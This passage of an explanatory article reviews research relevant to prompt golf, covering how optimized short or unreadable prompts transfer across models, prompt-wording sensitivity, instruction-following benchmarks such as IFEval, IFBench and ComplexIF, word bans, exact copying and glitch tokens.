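In an earlier experiment, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for five-token prompts that made a model complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. They made prompts on one model and tried them on others, using 15 models from before the chatbot era (*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*). The table lists their results for prompts made on BERT-base, a small Google model, alongside those of the other experiments. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

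| Prompts and measure | Models used to make them | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened worked examples: constraints matched, temperature 0 | 100% on four of six | 57% on average, counting unusable output as zero |
| Evil twins: replies with the top grade, out of 100 | 71 | 36 to 75 |
| Unnatural strings: questions about invented facts | 90% | 80%, against 98% for readable text |
| Unnatural strings: easy arithmetic problems | 31% | 54%, against 88% for readable text |
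| Five-token prompts made on BERT-base: facts completed | 50% | 25% on average |

The more the program cut from an example, the worse the example tended to work on other models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, the example shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B at temperature 0 had about 63 tokens and gave no usable output on any of the other five models. At temperature 0.5, the program cut less, leaving about 97 tokens, and that version averaged 93% on the other models. The shortest example, with 29 tokens, averaged under 50% at temperature 0. Prompt golf takes cutting to an extreme, so many record prompts will probably fail on other models.

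The evil twins earned more top grades on Google's Gemini Pro than on Vicuna-7B, the model used to make them, but this may overstate how well they transfer. Each search started from GPT-4's readable guess, and many twins still contained useful fragments such as "aerate soil", which could be enough for a capable model to work out the request. GPT-4 also graded the replies only on whether they answered the original prompt, a much easier standard to meet than an exact match.

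Duan and colleagues checked how much readable words contributed. The search began from shuffled words and exclamation marks, which scored 54% on invented facts and 27% on arithmetic when tested on the other models. The search therefore added about 26 percentage points on each test. The arithmetic score was higher on the other models partly because they are stronger models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

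They also compared their strings with prompts shortened by deleting all but the most influential 70% of the tokens. With these shortened prompts, no model tested solved more than 25% of the arithmetic problems. But in the example they print, the deletion removed the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem, so the comparison doesn't show that gibberish works better than a well-chosen short prompt.

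The prompts made using BERT-base did no better on other models than always giving the most common answer for each type of fact, which would score about 27%. Searching with two models sometimes helped. When BERT-base proposed tokens and Google's T5-large chose among them, average accuracy over all 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%. Another pairing did worse than either of its models alone.

### Accidents of one model or shared meaning

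Unreadable prompts may work because of quirks in a particular model. For example, training may have barely adjusted a rare token's vector, leaving the token with unintended effects. Alternatively, the prompts may carry meaning in a form that many models can use but people find hard to read.

The poor transfer of the BERT prompts and the most heavily cut worked examples suggests that they work through accidents of a particular model, as does the use of rare words in evil twins. Melamed and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell twins from readable prompts by the model's internal activity, and it was highly accurate even with only a few features. But strange text could produce unusual activity regardless of why it works, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers switched off the features that best separated the two groups, the performance of both kinds of prompt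 fell about equally in most layers.

Some strings worked on five models outside the search, which suggests that they carry meaning shared across models. The output's change from Arizona to Canada when the city changed also suggests this, since a meaningless trigger probably wouldn't produce such a fitting answer for a new city. The BERT and T5 pairing, which transferred best, also produced prompts with the largest share of real English words, 86%.

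Transfer alone can't settle the question, because models trained on much the same web pages may share the same accidents. Both explanations could also apply to a single prompt, if its recognisable words work across models and its fillers work on only one. If so, "six times seven" should transfer better than a jumble of the same length. None of these studies tested that directly or used a model newer than early 2025.

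### Short instructions against examples

Readable prompts can also ask for the same thing in very different ways. A player can write "Map a country to its capital city" before "Egypt", or give a few example pairs such as Japan and Tokyo. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both approaches create the same internal representation of the task.

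They compared attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. To find the heads that matter for examples, they first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, inserted one head's recorded output and measured

effect of the head = P(correct answer with the insertion) − P(correct answer without it).

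The researchers used the 20 heads with the largest effects. Adding up the recorded outputs of those heads gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task when the prompt contains only "Egypt". For instructions, they used the same method but replaced the scrambled examples with irrelevant text. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions.

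Instructions and examples shared only 4 of their top 20 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Both overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both the instruction and example vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, though in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. In the shared heads, activity differed less between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. Shortening an instruction may therefore change the model's internal processing less than replacing it with examples.

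Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a candidate by choosing heads differently. They looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever prompts involved the same relation, such as opposites, whether the prompts were in English, another language or multiple-choice form. Almost none of these heads were among those with the largest effect on the answer.

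In one test, Llama-3.1-70B received a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A vector recorded from the newly chosen heads on French examples of opposites raised that probability by 54 percentage points. A function vector recorded on the same examples mostly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one recorded on multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

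The model therefore seems to have a common representation of the relation, but the heads that most affect its output also encode the prompt's language and format. This could explain why two prompts with the same meaning can produce the same answer in different forms, which matters in prompt golf because an output with a stray bracket fails an exact match. Both studies used readable prompts and simple word tasks, so they don't show whether an evil twin and its original share a representation.

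## Wording experiments: what shortening a prompt does to reliability

Shortening a prompt changes its wording, and a model's output can change substantially even when the new wording means the same thing. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. To measure it, they keep the task, model and scoring fixed, vary only the prompt's wording or layout, and report how much the scores change.

### Mean, worst case and spread

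Suppose a tester has 100 sums and wants each reply to be just a number. The tester adds one of five instructions to every sum and counts the replies that give only the correct number. These figures are invented.

| Instruction | Hits on model A | Hits on model B |
|---|---|---|
| digits only | 92 | 80 |
| just the number | 90 | 80 |
| answer in figures | 88 | 80 |
| no words | 86 | 80 |
| a number and nothing else | 44 | 80 |

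Both models average 80. Model A's worst score is 44, and its spread, the best score minus the worst, is 48 points. Model B scores 80 on every instruction. A tester who tried only "digits only" would put model A 12 points ahead, and one who tried only the last instruction would put it 36 points behind.

Even when the spread is zero, a model can fail on different examples under different wordings. Model B misses 20 of the 100 sums under each of the five instructions, and if it misses a different 20 each time, it misses every sum once. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, and on two tasks more than 70% did. A golf hole has only one example, so the wording that is best on average may be a poor choice for it.

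### Changing only the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style of their prompts but kept the words the same. For example, "Answer:" might become "ANSWER:". They wrote rules to generate these layouts and tried ten random ones on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

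The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. These spreads come from only ten layouts, so the true spreads must be at least this large. A search over 320 layouts on GPT-3.5 gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one layout, a different layout reversed the lead, again by at least two points, about 14% of the time.

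### Sensitive models or strict scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often skip the model's written reply and compare the probabilities it gives to each option, as Sclar and colleagues did for their main results. Other tests use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed format and marks correct replies wrong if they use a different one.

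Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. They scored the replies in the usual way, then again with a second language model, which was given the correct answer and judged whether the reply meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 wordings from 28 percentage points to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

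Some sensitivity remained when people in the same study marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the model got the question right depended on the wording, and this share was 48% on the hardest science benchmark. These changes largely cancel out when the results are averaged.

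A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its own instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led to the same preferred reply on only eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for another. The test was tiny, and choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking one against a known answer. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results when they switched judges.

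Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, traced the effect of layout to replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Four models answered the same questions in five formats. The average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. When the prompt required JSON, a strict data format, Phi-4 usually began with a code-block marker, although the prompt ruled out such formatting. The program could read only 2.8% of those replies. A 24-token limit may also have cut some replies off before the answer.

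This dispute matters less in prompt golf, because strict scoring is part of the game. Tests that accept answers in different forms will therefore underestimate how much wording matters to a golfer.

### Newer models

Rewording a prompt hardly changes recent models' scores when a test measures only whether the answer is correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third asked for only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, statistical tests showed that the differences between prompts were within two points. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room for wording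 to improve them.

Two other tests also found that rewording prompts had little clear effect. In *SemVerBench* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 judged whether a software version met a requirement. Accuracy varied by at most 4.2 points across three phrasings, and by up to 3.3 points when the test was repeated unchanged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 prompts did not reliably shift four models' choices.

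The results differ when the output must take a particular form. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so no judge was involved. The table shows how often answers had the exact length requested under ten wordings of the same rule, averaged over the 11 models in the main analysis. The length given for each wording counts N, the required number of words, as one character.

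| Wording | Characters | Exact hits |
|---|---|---|
| Use no word count except N | 26 | 18.7% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 28 | 49.5% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 36 | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 37 | 39.0% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 43 | 50.1% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 43 | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 44 | 28.9% |
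| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 50 | 46.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 50 | 25.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 52 | 36.9% |

The mean success rate is 37%, the worst is 18.7% and the spread is 31.4 points. Switching from the second wording to the first would shorten the prompt by two characters and lower reliability by about 30 points. Across the ten wordings, prompt length is almost uncorrelated with success (about 0.07).

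Models followed the last wording in the table about 12 points less often than the plain instruction. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the cause, since all five people who checked that wording read it as requiring exactly N words. The ranking of models also changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 coming first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

Wording mattered less when the target was looser. When any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed, an "avoid" wording lowered reliability by 8.8 points, compared with 20.5 for the similar wording in the exact test, though the two tests used different sets of models. In a test that required JSON, the "avoid" wording did best, so these results don't give players a general rule about which words to use.

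Requests for a bare answer, which many golf holes need, also seem to be sensitive to wording. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much 29 models gained from reasoning step by step, compared with answering at once. Rewording the request for a bare answer reversed 13.2% of the comparisons between models on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the bare answer instead of requesting it, which a golfer cannot do, the figure fell to 1.3%.

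### Does a shorter prompt work less often?

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested 550 prompts with controlled variations in grammar and vocabulary on five models and found no correlation between a prompt's length and its accuracy. Small changes in wording could matter far more than length. On one model, replacing "may" with "might" in questions about film reviews lowered average accuracy by about 16 points.

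They also tried leaving out the instruction. One small model, OPT-IML 1.3b, still classified 93% of full-length film reviews correctly, about as many as with an instruction. On single sentences from reviews, omitting the instruction reduced its accuracy from about 93% to 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhan and colleagues compared wordings more directly on nine models. "Answer using exactly N words" produced the correct word count 54.9% of the time. "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" is twice as long and produced it 48.2% of the time. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" is only four characters longer than that, but its success rate was 36.7%. The extra length may have hurt accuracy a little, but moving the number to the end seems to have hurt it more.

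Other research seems to disagree about length. According to *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models fail more often on problems with longer statements, but longer problems may simply be harder. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) reports that unedited prompts produced the weakest replies and prompts improved with a checklist produced the best.

Differences in what the extra words do largely explain the disagreement. Zhan's longer instructions add no new requirement, while a checklist makes the writer add details that the model would otherwise have to fill in, such as the programming language. Cutting "Your answer should consist of a total of" removes nothing the model needs, but cutting "digits only" removes a requirement.

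### When the prompt leaves requirements out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. The study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and automatic checks tested the replies against all 20.

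In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Models were most reliable on unstated format requirements, reaching the 98% threshold in 70.7% of cases. They were least reliable on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather, reaching it in 22.9% of cases.

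Replying with just "42" is a format requirement, but that is only mildly encouraging for golfers. The format requirements in this experiment included opening with a summary, which chat models tend to do anyway, whereas a one-word reply goes against the habits of the wordier models that Borisov and colleagues tested.

Unstated requirements were also less stable. When the rest of the prompt changed, the rate at which models met them varied more than twice as much as it did for stated ones. When a newer version of GPT-4o or Llama 3 replaced an older one, that rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

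Stating every requirement can also make a prompt less reliable. Models met single requirements 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tested different combinations and dropped requirements that did not need stating. For product descriptions on the Llama model, the average prompt shrank from 303 tokens to 147, and the share of all requirements met rose from 83.5% to 92.2%.

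### Do newer models need fewer instructions?

Anthropic and OpenAI now recommend shorter prompts. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours short prompts that describe the result over long descriptions of the process. OpenAI tells developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*.

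This advice has limits. The Claude Code result comes from Anthropic's own tests of instructions for writing software, a task with many correct outputs. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* also warns that a vague prompt leads Claude to make assumptions that may not suit the task.

Independent evidence is mixed and comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 218 programming tasks. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's code worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited clearly from examples, and the Mistral results were mixed. The newer Mistral model was also far larger than the older one, so age may not explain the difference between them.

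In *小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化*, a post on a Japanese developers' site, Maruoka (2026) describes a small trial of shortening a prompt for drawing a park. Maruoka first expanded the prompt from 244 characters to 3,665, adding instructions wherever a weaker model went wrong, and then began trimming it on GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model. For a shortened prompt to pass, all three pictures it produced had to be acceptable, and their average score had to be at least as high as the long prompt's.

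That is a sensible procedure for one developer but a weak test. By the formula used earlier for perfect records, three successes in three tries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The trial also covers only one scene, and the same model, GPT-6.2 Sol, drew the pictures, scored them and proposed the changes.

### Are golfed prompts fragile?

A golfed prompt relies on the model's defaults, so it may stop working when a new model version or system prompt changes them. Yang and colleagues' results support this, as does the finding that the most heavily cut worked examples transferred poorly to other models. But neither experiment used golfed prompts, and model updates caused no large loss on most unstated requirements.

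How fragile a prompt is should depend on how narrowly it works. Under greedy decoding, the model has to prefer the right token at every step, including the step where it ends the reply. For each step, let the margin be

log P(right token) − log P(most probable other token),

and let m be the smallest margin in the reply. The prompt works if m is above zero. For "six times seven", the narrowest step might be the first, where "42" competes with "Six", or the last, where stopping competes with adding a full stop.

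Suppose an update moves m up or down by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the prompt breaks is then

Φ(−m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If m is 0.1, the right token is only about 1.1 times as probable as its rival, and the prompt has a 46% chance of breaking. If m is 3, the right token is 20 times as probable, and the chance is about one in 740. The size of the shift is invented, but the example shows how two prompts with perfect records could have very different prospects.

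Prompt golf gives no credit for how strongly the model prefers the required output, so the shortest prompt that works may well be one that barely works. Still, a minimal prompt can be reliable. "Six times seven" can't lose the word "seven" without losing the multiplication, yet the model may strongly prefer replying with a bare 42 to writing a full sentence. If it does, adding "digits only" would worsen the score and do little to improve reliability. A survey of earlier research in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) offers some support, reporting that models' replies depend less on wording when the models are more confident.

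An organiser can calculate m directly on an open model. On a commercial model that doesn't provide its probabilities, the organiser can make small changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as adding a full stop, writing "seven times six" or inserting a harmless system prompt, and run each version about 30 times. A prompt that relies on a strong default should still work after nearly all of these changes. If "XLII" works alone but fails with a full stop after it, it probably has a small margin.

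Running the original prompt more often can't replace this test. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that picked genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Each prompt gave very stable lists over repeated runs, but for some models the two prompts' lists had little in common. For this reason, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures stability across repeated runs separately from stability across wordings, with 30 runs of each of five wordings.

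Even a prompt with a large margin can fail if an update changes the model's default, as the GPT-4o update did with skimmable text. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could write two prompts for each of about 200 targets, one golfed and one with every requirement stated. After confirming that both work reliably on one version of a model, the researcher would try them on the next. With 200 targets, there would be a good chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. If golfed prompts failed more often only where their margins had been small, requiring a minimum margin would be enough to screen out the fragile ones. If they also failed more often where their margins had been large, players would have to retest their prompts after every update.

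## Instruction-following tests: exact outputs and banned words

A prompt golf task, or hole, can test whether a model infers a request from a few words, produces an exact string, adds nothing to it and avoids banned words. Any failure counts as a miss, so a single miss doesn't show which of these went wrong. The model may have misread the request, or it may have understood it and failed to carry it out.

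### Four ways to miss "42"

Suppose a player sends "six times seven, digits only, no full stop". Any of these invented replies would fail the hole.

| Reply | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 67 | The model thought the player wanted six and seven written as digits |
| 4 2 | It had the right number but wrote the wrong string |
| Answer: 42 | It added a word |
| 42. | It broke the ban on full stops |

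The organiser, who is exempt from the ban on typing digits, can test whether the model is able to output only the required string by sending "Reply with exactly 42 and nothing else". If the model returns 42 alone, the shorter prompts probably failed because they didn't specify enough. If it still adds a full stop, a clearer hint is unlikely to help.

A long winning prompt doesn't by itself show that a model follows instructions badly. Suppose model A answers "XLII" with 42, while model B explains Roman numerals and returns 42 only for "XLII in digits, nothing else". Model B obeyed every instruction it received, but needed a longer prompt because its default response didn't match the target. If the target had been an explanation of Roman numerals, model B would have had the shorter prompt. Tests of instruction following avoid this problem by stating every requirement in the prompt.

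### Tests that a program can score

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known instruction-following test. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a list of forbidden words, a fixed closing phrase or a reply without commas.

IFEval's strict scoring checks the reply as the model wrote it. Its loose scoring also checks seven altered versions, made by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or a combination of these. The reply passes if any version passes. A reply with "Sure, here it is:" on one line and 42 on the next would fail a strict check and pass a loose one, so strict scoring is closer to exact match in prompt golf. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring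 and 79.3% under loose scoring.

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. The paper introduces IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as starting with a verb, using no spaces, or putting a given word at an exact position in a given sentence. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

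Training on this kind of task helps models meet requirements, but it can make their answers worse in other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 whenever a program confirmed that it had met a requirement. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, although the training used different requirements from the test. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One model trained this way was given a mathematics problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include, and it repeated the words over and over without solving the problem. Such a model might still be useful for prompt golf, where only the output string counts.

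*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding successor so far. It uses 54 of IFBench's requirement types and places up to three requirements in a conversation with 4 to 10 user messages, then checks only the final reply. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement at least once in eight tries. The table shows the share of tasks in which models met all the requirements.

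| Requirements in the task | Average of 14 models | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33.4% | 59.3% |
| Two | 20.5% | 42.5% |
| Three | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| All tasks | 25.1% | 48.4% |

The 14 models don't include the newest ones of late 2026, which may do better. The ranking also favours commercial models, which reasoned through each task before replying, while most of the open models had reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%. But it also lengthened a typical response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, which would greatly worsen the score in a game that counts output tokens.

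Models met each requirement about as often in tasks with three requirements as in tasks with one. They passed fewer of the tasks with three mainly because there were more requirements to miss. A golf hole also combines requirements, since the reply must give the right number, in the right form, with no other text. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all three 73% of the time.

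Requirements stated at the start of the conversation were followed as well as those stated near the end, so a player who opens with "digits only" probably doesn't need to repeat it in a conversation of a few messages.

A checking program grades the same reply the same way every time, but it can be too strict or wrong. One ComplexIF task required each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program marked the reply as a failure. After an update to the checking programs, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed. Two other tests, *IFHierBench* (2026) and *LIFT* (2026), apply some requirements to only part of a reply. This distinction matters less in prompt golf, where the whole reply is often a word or two.

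### Exact wording, length and forbidden words

Exact wording was among the hardest kinds of requirement in ComplexIF. Models met requirements to repeat a given text only 23.6% of the time on average, ranging from 7% to 41%. This figure probably understates their ability. IFBench's requirements of this kind include "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." ComplexIF puts the first requirement of every task in the opening message and scores the reply to a message at least three turns later. By then, answering the latest request instead might be reasonable.

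Exact word counts are harder for models to meet than looser length limits. IFEval's length requirements mostly set a minimum, a maximum or a number of paragraphs, and Tülu 3 met 68.6% of them before its extra training and 89.3% afterwards. In the wording experiment by Zhan and colleagues, much newer models produced exact word counts only about half the time, even with one of the best instructions.

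Published results rarely include a separate score for avoiding forbidden words. Pyatkin and colleagues group forbidden words with required words, and Tülu 3's score for the whole group rose from 79.3% to 95.4%. A model can fail by omitting a required word or using a forbidden one, so the combined score doesn't show how well it avoids forbidden words.

### Does naming a banned word make it likelier?

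In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested word bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability of that word with and without the sentence "Do not use the word … anywhere in your answer", then sampled 16 replies to each prompt with the ban in place.

The more natural the word, the more often the model broke the ban. If P₀ is the probability of the word without a ban, the violation rate roughly follows

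σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This gives 5% for a word the model would almost never choose, 17% for one it would choose half the time, and 45% for one it would almost always choose. The observed rates were 5% for P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for P₀ of 0.8 or more.

By Rana's figures, naming the word in a ban raised its probability on only about 16% of prompts and lowered it or left it unchanged on the rest. Under greedy decoding, the model used the banned word on 624 prompts. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of those failures, compared with 13% of the successes. More often, the ban lowered the probability, but not enough. Among failures where the word was a very natural answer, the ban lowered its probability by only 19 percentage points on average, compared with 90 among successes.

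The probability of the word rose most where the model would otherwise have been unlikely to use it. In 62 such failures, it rose by an average of 41 points. But these cases were selected because the word appeared, which partly explains the high probability. Across all 1,004 prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the average rise was about one point or less.

The test was also unusually difficult because the model had to answer in one word, and the banned word was sometimes the only correct answer. In those cases, obeying the ban meant giving a wrong or vague answer. A ban on a word that isn't needed should be easier to obey. Rana tested only one model, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

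Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt gave a topic, told the model not to mention a word X, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured

Δ = log₂ P(X at this point) − average log₂ P(X after the longest texts).

A Δ of 1 means that X is twice as probable as after the longest texts. Δ was generally positive right after the ban. Mann and colleagues interpret this as a rebound like the one people experience when they try not to think of a white bear. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

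This is weaker evidence than Rana's that bans backfire. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, whether or not a ban mentioned it, and the comparison with much later points in the text doesn't remove that effect. The measure is also based on probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a model would have written the word.

Rana suggests describing what the answer should contain instead of naming what it shouldn't, but hasn't tested this. The instruction "Digits only" already does this, and it is shorter than a list of phrases to avoid. Most of the negative wordings in Zhan and colleagues' experiment did worse than the plain instruction, which gives Rana's suggestion some support.

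### Copying a string exactly

Where the rules allow quoting, a prompt that quotes the target works only if the model copies it exactly. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they often stopped early or wrote far too many. Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty replies, none for random strings.

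The scoring removed quotation marks, spaces and introductory lines before comparing the strings, so the test measures whether a model can produce the string but not whether it adds any of these.

A likely explanation is that models keep their place by matching text. After copying "qzv", a model locates "qzv" in the original and writes whatever comes next. In a run of 300 b's, matching can't distinguish one position from another, so the model has to count. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found supporting evidence by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changing some symbols at random. The three leading models they tested copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

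Guo and colleagues prove that some simplified transformers can't solve this problem. These models know a token's position only through an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond a certain distance. If a model has D layers, stores numbers in p bits, and has an adjustment that levels off after nᵢ tokens in layer i, one more repetition makes no difference after

n₁ + … + n_D + D × 2ᵖ

repetitions. The reason is rounding. When a computer keeps adding the same small number to a rounded total, the total eventually stops changing. A model that correctly writes another "b" at that point will go on writing it until it runs out of room.

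The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method most leading models use to represent position. But small RoPE models that the researchers trained showed the same weakness. Near the longest training length, the models copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings made of one repeated letter, with large differences between training runs.

The researchers also built a two-layer model that avoids the problem. It tracks each token's distance from a marker by its remainders when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The twelfth token, for example, has remainders 2, 5, 1 and 12. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders, so the model can tell the tokens apart even if they are all "b". After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, it copied strings of up to about 5,005 letters almost perfectly.

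Strings with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, such as repetitive ones, can be among the hardest for a chat model to produce exactly. "Ha, fifty times" is a very short description of a long output, but the model has to count to fifty to stop in the right place.

Models can also fail to copy long, ordinary texts exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small open models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code. When the models failed, they mainly substituted a plausible word partway through or continued past the end of the passage. These errors clustered where the model gave the top tokens nearly equal probability, and such small margins can also make a golfed prompt fragile. Adding a component that adjusted these close choices raised the share of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms.

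Even very small error rates matter over a long copy, as *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out. If a model gets each token right with probability 1 − e, independently, it copies N tokens without a mistake with probability

(1 − e)ᴺ.

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of getting each token wrong, independently of the others, its chance of producing an exact output is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and under 1% for 5,000. The chance of such an error in "42" is negligible, so a model that fails to return it has almost certainly failed for another reason.

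### Tokens that some models could not repeat

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, February 2023) described a set of single tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Asked to repeat it, ChatGPT wrote "distribute" and an older OpenAI model wrote "disperse", according to the discussion thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's replies vary at temperature zero.

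The discovery came from a study of how the models represent tokens as vectors. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins say they noticed unusual tokens close to the average of all 50,257 vectors in the vocabulary. ChatGPT seemed to handle the tokens normally by 14 February, though other OpenAI models still behaved strangely.

Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to developers building the tokenizer and training the model in separate steps. A string can get its own token in the first step but hardly ever appear in the training text. The model then has little chance to learn what the token stands for, so it can't reliably write it back. Land and Bartolo developed ways to find these tokens automatically from the tokenizer, the model's weights and its replies.

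The problem also appears in later models. A blog post by Willison (2025) describes a search for such tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which were told to repeat a string and output nothing else. They treated " Nameeee", with a leading space, sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

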